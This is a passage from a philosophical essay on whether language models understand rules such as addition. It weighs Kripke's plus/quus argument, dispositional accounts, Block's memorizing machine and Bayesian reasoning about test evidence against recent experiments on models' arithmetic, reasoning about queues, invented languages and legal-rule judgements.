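The opposite case is an apparent manifestation without the state. David Lewis imagined a man who hates styrofoam so much that he tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish comes to pieces when struck, but it isn't fragile. A pupil who copies 1002 from his neighbour's page is like the dish. Understanding may well explain his correct answer, but it is the neighbour's understanding, and he would have copied 1004 if the neighbour had written that. A model that finds the answer earlier in its prompt may be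 doing the same, in which case its success is good evidence that it can copy.

### What "merely" denies

Every display of grasping a rule is a performance, so grasping and performing are not alternatives. Even an expert mathematician can show that she understands the rule "+2" only by writing, speaking or doing something else. Anyone who criticizes a model for "merely performing" therefore has to deny something about where the performance came from.

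Ryle describes a clown who trips as a clumsy man does, but on purpose and after much rehearsal. The audience admires the tripping itself. A hidden, inner act of clowning may accompany it, but none has to, because the clown differs from the clumsy man in what he can do and has practised.

A critic who denies that a model grasps a rule might mean that its correct outputs were lucky or copied. More often, perhaps, critics have in mind something like a beginner who has memorized the first eight moves of a chess opening. His good moves come reliably from a lasting state rather than from luck or from copying someone at the board. But that state covers far less than knowing how to play, and his ninth move is likely to reveal this. So a critic can grant that a model's correct outputs come from a lasting state and still deny that the state is an understanding of the rule.

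"It merely predicts the next token" expresses none of these criticisms, because it is equally true of a model that works out each term by addition and one that has stored the terms. A critic who uses the phrase still has to say what is wrong with how the model arrives at its predictions. Someone who says that the model grasps the rule also has to support her claim, which implies that whatever produced these figures would also produce the right ones in other cases.

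### Which part of a model could be in the state

If a model does understand "+2", something about it must stay true between one performance and the next. The weights are the obvious candidate. Suppose a company saves a model's weights to a disk and switches off its computers for the night. Someone who locates the understanding in the weights can say that the model knows how to play chess all the time, not just while making a move, because the numbers on the disk stay the same. The model would then be like a sleeping chess player, who knows the game although nothing she is doing shows it.

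The comparison between a sleeping player and stored weights is imperfect. The player has everything she needs to play once someone wakes her, whereas weights on a disk can't do anything until software loads them and a computer runs them. In Kenny's terms, the weights are at most a large part of the vehicle, and the assembled system has the capacity. The ordinary meaning of "can" doesn't settle whether a system keeps that capacity while its parts are stored separately, and little seems to depend on the answer.

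Someone who identifies the model's knowledge of chess with its activations has to say that the model knows chess only while it is making a move. Most of the activations behind a single token disappear within moments. The software usually keeps some of them so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for each new token, but it may discard these too if the user leaves. If she returns on Thursday to a game she began on Monday, the software recomputes them from the saved text. On this view, the model would have lost its knowledge of chess on Monday evening and regained it on Thursday, which nobody would say of a human player who slept in between. For a familiar game or an ordinary arithmetic rule, it is better to regard the activations as part of exercising a capacity than as the capacity itself.

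A model's weights do not contain a rule that a user has just made up. Suppose she tells the model to add 2 each time, except after a number ending in 6, when it must add 4, so that the series runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20. The same weights would continue "0, 2, 4, 6" with 8 for any other user. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that a child who could learn grammar and a scholar who knows it but isn't using it are both potential knowers, in different senses. The weights might put a model in the scholar's position for "+2", but they put it in the child's position for the invented rule. Anything beyond that depends on the prompt and the activations computed from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports an increasing role for learning at the time of use.

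So a model could be in a state of understanding the invented rule for the length of one text, much as a chess player can know a house rule for one evening. But the player still has the rule in mind while she makes tea, whereas a model's activations, once the software discards them, can be restored only from the saved text. Until then, the model resembles someone who has forgotten the rule but has it in a notebook. Some philosophers would count the notebook as part of what the person knows. They might say the same of the *harness*, van Duijn and colleagues' name for the program that builds a model's prompts, manages stored information and calls other software. The model and the harness together would then be in the state of understanding the rule.

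Wittgenstein's demand for two criteria applies to all these candidates. As the blog post *Understanding, States and Correctness* (2014) notes, nothing in the idea of a state of an apparatus excludes computers, and a model seems better placed than a brain to meet the demand, because its developers can read all its weights. But having a list of billions of numbers is not the same as knowing the construction in the relevant sense. Someone who reads the pins of a music box can say which tune it will play. To do the equivalent for a model, researchers would have to find the part of the computation that adds 2 and identify it by how it works, which those who study circuits are attempting. The same post adds that a causal process may surprise us but cannot make a mistake. The weights can explain why a model wrote 1004, but 1004 is wrong because of what "add 2" requires, and nobody could learn that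 from the weights alone. Without an independent description of the mechanism, an observer must infer from the outputs alone both that there is a lasting state and which rule it is an understanding of.

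## What a finite set of correct outputs leaves open

The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2n, where n is a term's position in the series, and that formula makes the fifth term 10. But the series also fits

$$2n + c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$$

for any number c. At each of the first four positions one of the brackets is zero, so c makes no difference. At the fifth position the brackets multiply to 24, and the term is 10 + 24c. If c is 1/24, the series runs 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 17, 29.

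A fifth term of 10 would rule out every value of c except zero. But adding the factor (n − 5) gives a new family of formulas that agree on five terms and differ at the sixth. The same method works after any finite number of terms, so a thousand correct terms from a language model still fit infinitely many rules. This is called underdetermination, where the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses.

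How much a series leaves open depends on which rules one considers. Someone who knows the series is arithmetic needs only two terms to work out the rest. The formula with c in it looks contrived, and most people would never consider it.

Neural networks can themselves produce less contrived rivals to the correct rule. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on values of x² for x between −1 and 4. A network of this type can only join straight segments together. Its error never exceeded 0.27 within the training range, but such a network continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. If that line left the curve at x = 4 with the curve's slope at that point, it would reach 64 at x = 10, where x² is 100. More examples from inside the range would help the network place its bends, but they would not make the last segment curve. Language models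 are far larger and do not simply fit one curve, so we can't infer from these numbers how they add. But the example shows that a rule can be nearly right throughout a tested range and badly wrong outside it, even if nobody designed it to mislead.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the best-known example of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that every number you have ever added was smaller than 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A "bizarre skeptic" then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

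$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5 to be faithful to what you meant. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because there are always numbers too large for a given person to have added.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild" but not logically impossible, so he thinks some fact ought to refute it. You might say that you meant to apply the same function as before. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's reply that he had only ever given himself a finite number of examples of that function, all of which are also examples of quus. You might say instead that you learned a general method, such as putting two heaps of marbles together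 and counting the result. The sceptic then asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 when one of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more.

Kripke's example supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can tell from your past answers whether you meant plus or quus. The second is that nothing about you makes it true that you meant plus and not quus. The first can be true without the second. If a coin rolls under the floorboards, we may never find out whether it landed heads, but it still landed one way or the other. Kripke's sceptic thinks there is no such fact about what you meant by "plus", just as there is no fact about whether Hamlet had a birthmark on his left shoulder, because Shakespeare never specified it.

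The sceptic grants you a perfect memory and complete access to your own mind and behaviour, and still concludes that there is no fact about whether you meant addition or quaddition. Paul Boghossian infers that the argument isn't about the limits of what people can know, though Ginsborg disagrees. Kripke is unimpressed by the reply that addition is simpler than quaddition. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one hypothesis to another only when there is a fact for them to be right or wrong about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. Kripke finds it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything, and he tries to avoid this by appealing to a community whose members agree in their answers.

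### Would a disposition settle it?

The most widely discussed reply to the sceptic appeals to what you would say if asked. Before anyone asked you for 68 + 57, it was already true that you would answer 125, whereas a person who meant quus would have answered 5. This fact about you goes beyond your past answers, and the ability account appeals to facts of this kind. Kripke raises three objections to the reply, known as the problems of finitude, error and normativity.

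The finitude problem is that your dispositions to answer cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you would give no answer. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that never arise. For example, a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing in any relevant way, whereas you would need a vastly larger brain to add those numbers. You would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen if you had a brain the size of the universe, but nobody thinks this gives you the potential to beat him now.

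A better answer may be to look at the steps of the calculation. To add two numbers of any length in columns, a person needs to know what to write for each pair of digits, with or without a carry. There are only 200 such cases, so someone could test them all. Blackburn makes a similar suggestion when he speaks of repeating procedures that a person is disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, which is what the dispositions were supposed to explain. If we instead describe the steps as mere habits of writing digits, the sceptic can imagine a habit that would change after the trillionth column.

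David Lewis answers that someone with such a habit would no longer be going on in the same way. On his view, some properties are more natural than others, and a person means the most natural function that fits what they do. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because it involves doing one thing or another depending on the size of the numbers. Lewis uses the naturalness of physical properties to explain laws of nature, but Boghossian doubts that it has any clear counterpart for mathematical functions.

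The error problem concerns people who are disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. If he means by "plus" whatever he is disposed to answer, he has correctly computed some other function. Jared Warren (2020) therefore counts only answers that people give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and sober, and requires the proportion of deviant answers to approach zero as the number of questions grows. This allows a tired or drunk person who makes mistakes to still mean addition. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a clear-headed person who always gives the sum might still mean something else by "plus" and be making a mistake every time. Warren would presumably deny that this is possible, since on his theory meaning addition consists in having the stable disposition. Smith is a harder case for him, because Smith forgets to carry even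 when he is sober. Warren could add that Smith is also disposed to withdraw his 28 after counting out 38 pebbles. He would then need to explain, without mentioning what Smith means, why the disposition to withdraw the answer matters more than the disposition to give it.

The normativity problem is that a disposition settles only what you will answer, while meaning addition seems to settle what you should answer. Anandi Hattiangadi, Åsa Wikforss and others doubt that meaning imposes obligations. A shopkeeper who tells a customer that 68 + 57 is 126 to overcharge her has answered incorrectly and behaved badly, but he hasn't broken any duty that comes from the meaning of "plus". If they are right, a theory of meaning needs to specify which answers are correct, but not explain why anyone ought to give them. It would still have to solve the error problem.

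Kripke also considers a machine that embodies the addition function, but a machine is finite too, and it can break down. If a worn gear makes an adding machine display 5, we call this a malfunction because we know its designer meant it to add. Nobody designed a language model's method of addition; the model acquired whatever method it has in training. Its developers wanted it to add correctly, so we can still say that 5 is the wrong answer. It is less clear whether their intention could make the output a failed attempt at addition rather than a correct result of some other function.

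### A conversation from stored replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that gives all the right answers but gets them in a way that seems to involve no intelligence. In his example, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and arrange them as a tree that branches wherever the other person could say something different. At each turn, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and sends the stored reply. The programmers might base all the replies on what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have said.

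Nobody could distinguish the machine from Aunt Bertha in an hour of conversation, so it would pass the Turing test. Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent, because all it does is look up replies that other people thought of. He calls his general view *psychologism*, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could have all the same dispositions, including how they would have answered questions that nobody asked, and only one of them might be intelligent.

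Block's machine challenges the ability account more seriously than the table of falling objects did, because that table had no entry for 2.5 seconds. A defender could reply that the machine also lacks an ability, since it cannot respond after an hour. But Block could make the tree long enough to cover a human lifetime, and Aunt Bertha could not respond beyond that either.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes the worry about memorised answers as the best argument against behavioural tests. Shieber replies that a machine relying on such answers could not exist, because its tree of possible conversations would be too large. If the other person has only a hundred sensible things to say at each turn and speaks once a minute, there are 100^60, or 10^120, possible conversations after an hour, while the observable universe contains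 about 10^80 atoms.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a test a memorizing machine could pass under the laws of nature. He first derives a limit from the age of the universe, then shows that communication time lowers it, because a larger store holds more replies but signals take longer to cross it. His supplement, *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, expresses the limit in terms of the store's radius and how densely it can hold information.

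Shieber's argument is a good reply to the worry that a machine which passes a long test might have memorised its answers. It doesn't refute Block's view of what intelligence is, because if an unintelligent system could even in principle have all the right dispositions, then having them isn't the same as being intelligent. But someone who wants to know whether an actual language model understands something can ignore physically impossible machines.

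### Counting sums

The same argument works for addition. Suppose a model has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 ordered pairs, so a model with a trillion weights would have to fit more than 10^26 answers into each weight to store them all. If a model correctly adds pairs chosen at random from the whole range, then it can't be reading the answers from a complete table. A test on numbers below 1,000 is much weaker evidence, because a model could easily store the answers to all one million pairs.

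But a model without a complete table of answers may still lack the general rule. For example, it might add in columns but use a shortcut, deciding whether to carry into a column by checking only the three columns immediately to the right. The shortcut fails when the digits in each of those three columns add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right, because that carry should pass through all three. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten and a carry arrives about half the time, so the shortcut gets roughly one column in 2,000 wrong. It gets more than 99% of random twenty-digit sums completely right, but it gives 90,000 as the answer to 99,999 + 1.

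A model could combine this shortcut with a small store of answers to sums a tester is likely to try, such as 99,999 + 1. This patchwork of partial methods would take up very little space and pass most tests. The possibility isn't far-fetched, since Nikankin and others, cited by Barman and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and not a general algorithm. Shieber's argument can't rule out such a patchwork, because the argument depends on the enormous size of a complete store. To expose the shortcut, a tester would have to deliberately choose sums with long chains of carries, which she would only know to do if she had already thought of the shortcut.

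### How much a correct answer proves

Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure how far a set of answers favours one hypothesis over another. Let R be the hypothesis that a model has a general rule, S the hypothesis that it has a store of familiar cases, and E the answers that it gave. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

After the test, the odds that the model has the rule equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more probable the model's answers are if it has the rule than if it doesn't.

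Suppose that the general rule gives the right answer 99% of the time on every kind of question, while the store is right 99% of the time on familiar questions and 10% of the time on others. A correct answer to a familiar question is equally probable on both hypotheses, so no number of such answers changes the odds. A correct answer to an unfamiliar question multiplies the odds in favor of the rule by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9, and five independent ones multiply them by about 95,000. After those five, someone who began by thinking the store a thousand times more likely than the rule should think the rule about 95 times more likely. A wrong answer to an unfamiliar question would divide the odds by 90.

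These numbers assume that the questions are unfamiliar. Suppose there is a one in five chance that all five questions, with their answers, were in the training text. If the model has only a store, it has about a 19% chance of getting all five right, compared with 95% if it has the rule. The five correct answers therefore multiply the odds that it has the rule by about 5 instead of 95,000. Asking more questions from the same source wouldn't help if they all leaked together, since the factor can never rise above 5. Writing new questions would be much more useful.

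A test can't distinguish the rule from a rival that gives wrong answers only beyond the tested range, even if every question is new. Both predict the same answers on the test, so the results don't change their relative odds. If you thought addition was a thousand times more likely than some version of quus, you should still think so after any number of sums on which the two agree.

A wider test is still useful because it eliminates rival rules that go wrong earlier. Suppose you begin by giving addition a probability of one half, rules that first go wrong with one-digit numbers a quarter, rules that first go wrong with two-digit numbers an eighth, and so on. If you establish conclusively that a model can add numbers of every length up to ten digits, the remaining rivals are those that started with a combined probability of 1/2048, so the odds on addition are now 1,024 to 1. The same results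 could leave you with very different odds if you had a particular reason to expect trouble at eleven digits, such as knowing that the training text contained hardly any sums with numbers longer than ten digits. In that case you should have given much more probability to a failure at that point, and success on shorter sums would not have reduced it relative to addition.

### Does Kripke's argument single out language models?

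Barman and colleagues argue that no finite set of successes establishes a rule, comparing a model's training examples to your past sums in Kripke's story. Their conclusion is right, and researchers should take it seriously if they say a model has "learned the rule" after one test on *out-of-distribution* examples, which differ from its training data.

They also reject several proposed solutions. One is that training gives a model a disposition, because it fixes the probabilities of what comes next even in contexts that never occurred. They answer that we still can't tell whether this is a disposition to add or to quadd. Another is that the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure. They answer that this shows only that someone could program a transformer to follow a rule, not that a transformer can learn new rules for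 itself.

A third response comes from the theory of learning in the limit. A learner can assume that a general claim is true and drop it if a counterexample appears. Such a learner changes its mind at most once and eventually reaches the right answer, although it may never know that its answer is final. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes the words in the claim keep the same meaning as more cases appear, an assumption Kripke's sceptic disputes.

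That is a fair reply on the sceptic's behalf, but it isn't clear that someone testing a model needs to answer the sceptic. To mark the answers, she has to take for granted that she knows what she means by "plus". She wants to know whether the model will go on giving the sum. For that purpose the claim about evidence is enough, and the formula with c in it already establishes that claim. Barman and colleagues say that Kripke's argument differs from general doubts about induction, which is true of the claim about facts, but their conclusion about benchmarks doesn't depend on the claim about facts.

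Barman and colleagues say that we should not expect models to learn to follow rules from finite use, and that the plus/quus problem predicts a collapse on longer sums. Kripke's argument doesn't predict this, since it applies just as well to someone who adds perfectly all her life. Children also learn addition from a finite number of examples, so if finite examples could never produce a grasp of the rule, no child would grasp it. Barman and colleagues recommend testing for abstraction (replacing particular numbers with variables) and recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results). These may be better tests than ordinary benchmarks, but they also give finitely many results, and a recursive procedure could change after more steps than anyone has checked.

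Boghossian observes that the sceptical argument relies only on features of content, not on what has the content, so it should apply to anything that means or represents something. In that sense it gives no more reason to doubt a model than to doubt a person. We have other reasons to treat them differently. Other people have brains much like ours and learned arithmetic in much the same way, and we have never met an adult who quadds. With a model, we might expect behaviour to change at the edge of its training data, and Barman and colleagues found a sharp drop in performance there in the models they trained on addition. That is a good reason to test models beyond the edge, but it comes from experience with neural networks and not from Kripke. Such tests require knowing where the edge is, and the developers of most leading models don't publish their training text.

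## Experiments that carry a rule beyond familiar cases

Researchers who cannot see a model's training text can still write questions that it is unlikely to contain. They usually keep a rule fixed and change something that doesn't affect it. A person who can add gets the same total from 276 + 348 as from 348 + 276, uses the same steps on longer numbers, and could learn to use letters in place of digits. A model's answers should stay correct after such changes if they come from the rule, but may not if they come from memorized sums or patterns tied to certain numerals.

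Success on the changed questions counts against any rival explanation that depended on the changed feature, but not against a rule like quus that gives wrong answers only on other questions. Failure is harder to interpret. It shows that the answers depended on something the rule doesn't mention, perhaps because the model has no general rule. But the change may also have made the question harder to read or longer to work out, which could cause even a system that has the rule to fail.

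### Addition in a different order and with letters for digits

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this kind. Several dozen models released between 2023 and early 2025 had to add numbers of up to 20 digits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% right, GPT-4o 93.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 43.3%. There are so many possible sums of this size that the better scores can't come from a complete table of answers.

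Reversing the order of the two numbers in a sum often changed whether a small model added them correctly. Llama 3.1 8B got one order right and the other wrong for 13,324 of 50,000 pairs, or 27%, when the software always chose the most probable token. Yan and colleagues take such cases as direct evidence against a grasp of the rule. However, errors unrelated to order can produce the same pattern, as they would in a person who often slips. A model that gets 43% of sums right and makes only such errors could get just one order right for as many as half of all pairs.

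If the differences between the two orders were random errors, they should vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers sampled tokens with some randomness and took ten answers to each sum. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference appeared in all ten answers for only six of 50,000 pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger and more accurate, it did so for 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%. Random errors could hardly explain those, so the larger model's method of adding seems to depend on the order of the numbers in a small share of cases.

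The third test replaced the ten digits with letters, so that 1996 + 126 became "dcce + dae". The prompt included the sum of every pair of letters, instructions for adding in columns and two worked examples. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 93.4% to 9.6% for GPT-4o and from 98.9% to 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a *reasoning model* (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), did best, falling from 99.2% to 56.0%.

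These large drops suggest that the models' skill at addition is tied to ordinary numerals. But the letters also cause a difficulty unrelated to addition. The tokenizer may turn "dcce" into one or two tokens, and the model then has to work out which letters they contain before it can line up any columns.

A second experiment makes this explanation more plausible. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) also replaced the digits, but they put a space between the symbols, used numbers of only three to five digits and accepted answers in ordinary digits. With meaningless strings of letters as symbols, GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right, compared with 9.6% in the other study. Relabelling alone therefore can't explain the lower score. Length, spacing and the notation of the answer must matter a great deal, although these two studies don't show how much each contributes.

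The models in the second experiment probably translated the symbols back into digits and then added as usual, as many people would. The experiment shows that a model can add in a new notation by translating it into a familiar one, but not that it has a procedure that works equally well in any notation.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on sums written in letters. Its accuracy rose from 0.6% to 30.7% on letters but fell from 83% to zero on digits. A copy trained on digits reached 97% on digits and zero on letters. If training had improved a general procedure for adding, some of the improvement should have carried over. The model trained on letters may have failed on digits only because it lost the habit of answering in them, but that would not explain why the copy trained on digits gained nothing on letters.

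### Sums disguised as questions

*Semantic Deception* mainly tested whether the meaning of the symbols could interfere with addition. In the hardest condition, the symbols for 34825 + 6071 spelled out "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The prompt explained that "what" meant 3, "is" meant 4, "France" meant plus, and so on, so the correct answer was 40896 rather than "Paris".

The table gives the share of correct sums. Each figure comes from five sums, each attempted ten times. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

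| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that form a request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that form a question with a short answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

GPT-4o always tried to do the sum and never answered "Paris" or anything like it, but it still got most of the sums wrong in the last condition. The meaning of the words must therefore have interfered with the translation into digits, the addition, or both. The experiment doesn't separate the two steps, so a wrong answer could come from misreading a word, such as taking "is" to be 8, or from adding incorrectly.

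De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine capacity to reason, which is hard to reconcile with o1 getting 247 of its 250 sums right. The poor results of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 don't show this either, because people are prone to similar interference. Someone who has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue will be slower and make more mistakes, but nobody infers that she doesn't know her colours. The experiment had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would write 40896 correctly.

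### Correct sums with incorrect working

Barman and colleagues told a model how to add two numbers and had it record the state of the calculation after each step and then give the sum, so that they could check how it reached a correct total. Their prompt described a recursive procedure that adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes down one digit of the result, removes the last digits, and repeats with the digits that remain. The researchers used 100 pairs of numbers at each length.

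Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90% of the five-digit sums and 39% of the 35-digit sums right. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the procedure. For 55900 + 40560, it removed the digits properly but wrote 0 as the next digit of the result at every step. Its final state would have given 100000, but it correctly answered 96460.

Across all the lengths tested, the model removed digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but it wrote the correct new carry in only 49.4%, about as often as it would have by always writing the same value. Of its 594 correct sums, only 28 matched the result of its own final step. The correct answers conform to the rule of addition, but the model did not produce them by following the supplied procedure.

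The model may still have been following a general rule. It could have added the numbers in its usual way and filled in the record separately. When asked for only the sum, it got 26% of the 35-digit sums right, so it had another method. The researchers had also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model works at length before it answers. The experiment is good evidence that this model, used in this way, does not reliably carry out a procedure it has just read, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model can add.

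### One queue described in two ways

Questions about order allow a similar test without arithmetic. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) describes a queue by comparing neighbours in shuffled sentences, then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version describes the same queue but rewords some sentences, for example changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". The queues have between 4 and 1,024 people. A model counts as competent only if it answers both versions correctly at every length.

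GPT-4.1, from 2025, answered 98% of the questions correctly for queues of four and 73% for queues of 1,024. It got both versions right for 97% of the queues of four and 57% of the queues of 1,024, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered its accuracy on the first version from 93% to 71%, averaged over all queue lengths. It answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was the correct answer to only half of them.

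These questions are easier than they look because the person at the front of the queue appears in only one sentence, as the one in front. Jiang and Zhai point out that a model could find that sentence and answer correctly without working out the rest of the order. A correct answer for 1,024 people therefore doesn't show that the model followed a long chain of inference, and a wrong one may mean only that it couldn't find one sentence among a thousand.

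Giving the same answer however a question is worded is evidence that a model has a rule only when the answers are also right, since a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent. In a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers disabled some of the attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then gave the same answer to both versions of the question for 93% of queues, up from 81%, but its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59% on the first version and from 59.5% to 52% on the second.

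The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B further on pairs of relation words other than "in front of" and "behind", then tested it on those two. Training it to imitate correct answers raised its score to 100% on the practised words but left it at about 56% on the new ones. Rewarding it instead for being right and for agreeing across versions raised its score on the new words from 56% to 81%. Testing only the practised words would have missed this difference. The two kinds of training used different data and amounts of computing, so the result doesn't show that rewards are generally the better method. Even the improved model did badly on the longest queues.

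### Invented languages and everyday rules

In some experiments, models have applied a rule to new cases more successfully. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several models without giving any examples of correct sentences. They argue against the view that a language model only recombines surface patterns of words, which many people associate with the phrase "stochastic parrot". They chose rules whose correct results look very unlike ordinary text, so that following surface patterns would usually produce the wrong output.

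One test used three prompts and a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same thing but included the list. The third presented the list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's stories, the typical share of letter pairs that came from the list was zero with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. OLMo, an open model, showed much the same contrast. If the models were just repeating what was in the prompt, the second and third prompts should have given similar results.

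In other tests, models had to add a second, irrelevant verb beside each main verb, or translate into a code. In the hardest translation task, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, and some models produced it exactly. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so direct recall is very unlikely.

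The results are strong evidence against the view that repetition of surface patterns explains everything these models do. They are weaker evidence on whether a model has mastered a rule, because the researchers looked for movement in the predicted direction, not for consistently correct use. A story can contain many rare letter pairs without obeying the rest of the description. A model could also pass the story test if it had learned from millions of instructions to treat "write in" differently from "here is a list". That would be a general and useful ability, but only an ability to recognise what kind of thing a prompt asks for. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction based on meaning exists, not that the models understand as people do. A version of Llama with no training in following instructions had the weakest results, using the rare pairs hardly more in the third condition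 than in the second.

Unlike addition, everyday rules sometimes leave the right answer open to dispute. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings in a quiet guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a customer with an unruly monkey does the reverse. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule in cases like these.

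Their first experiment, completed in January 2025, compared 115 people with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. Half of the stories were already online, and the researchers wrote the other half after the models' training data ended. The wording and purpose of a rule both affected the judgements of people and of every model, on old and new stories. Unexpectedly, breaking the wording of a rule had a smaller effect on the new stories, both for people, whose ratings rose by 2.78 points rather than 3.08, and for all four models. The models couldn't have produced this shared shift by memorising answers to the old stories.

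However, the new stories closely resemble the old ones. "No Dogs Permitted" became "Dogs are forbidden", the guide dog became a service dog and the monkey became a parrot. A model could judge each new case by its resemblance to a stored one, just as Hahn and Chater's second speaker inflects a new verb like the most similar verb he knows. The study excludes recall of the published answers, as its authors say, but it doesn't exclude judgment by resemblance. Testing rules with no published counterpart would help.

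Later experiments brought the number of models to 13 and found that giving models more room to reason made no detectable difference to most models' judgements. Nunes and colleagues think their results suggest a "standing semantic competence" that doesn't usually depend on extended deliberation. The evidence fits this well if "standing" means that the weights give the model a general ability to weigh wording against purpose. But a model that compares each case with stored examples would also have a standing ability and wouldn't need long deliberation either.

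### A missing rule or a limit on performance

The main reply to the failures described above is that models may have some competence with the rule, but the tests push past its limits or hide it. People who can add also make mistakes in long sums. The psychologist Graham Hitch found in 1978 that people adding in their heads made more errors when they had to remember digits or partial results for longer. People do better with a pencil, so we don't conclude from these errors that they lack the rule.

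Occasional slips explain some failures on longer sums better than others. Someone who slips in 2% of columns will get 90% of five-digit sums right and 49% of 35-digit sums. Qwen3-32B fell from 90% to 39%, which is not much steeper, so its fall alone is weak evidence that it lacks a rule. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to zero on the same questions, whereas a constant rate of slips would have left it at about 25%.

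Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank described a related problem in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a young child may understand a story but fail to answer questions about it because the questions are too complicated. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The second method doesn't require the model to understand a question about grammar. Hu and Frank found that models scored higher on tests with fewer auxiliary demands, and the gap was largest for smaller models with less training.

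A less demanding test of the sums in letters would compare the probability a model gives to the correct string with the probability it gives to a string with one wrong letter. If models that fail to write the answer usually give the correct string the higher probability, the original test missed some of their ability. But easier tests also make lucky answers more likely. Barman and colleagues gave models a geometrical rule and asked for a yes or no, along with the calculation. OLMo 2 32B was right 57% of the time, but only 18% of its responses combined a correct answer with sound working.

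The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf count the neglect of auxiliary demands as one form of *anthropocentric bias*, the habit of judging models by assumptions that hold only for people. Another form is dismissing a method because it isn't the human one, such as thinking that a model can't really add unless it carries digits from right to left. On the ability account, a different method is not an objection if the model reaches the right totals across the whole range. Qwen3-32B's incorrect records still count as errors, though, because the prompt explicitly asked for the right-to-left procedure.

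To test for a performance limit, as for a masked disposition, researchers remove the suspected demand and see whether the right answers return. Barman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short calculations with up to five numbered operations on small numbers. The model got 99.6% of the single operations right, but 27.5% of the calculations when it had to give only the final answer. When it could write down the intermediate results of the same operations, it got 97.2% of the calculations right. The prompt supplied the procedure both times, so the low score must have come from having to finish the calculation without writing anything down.

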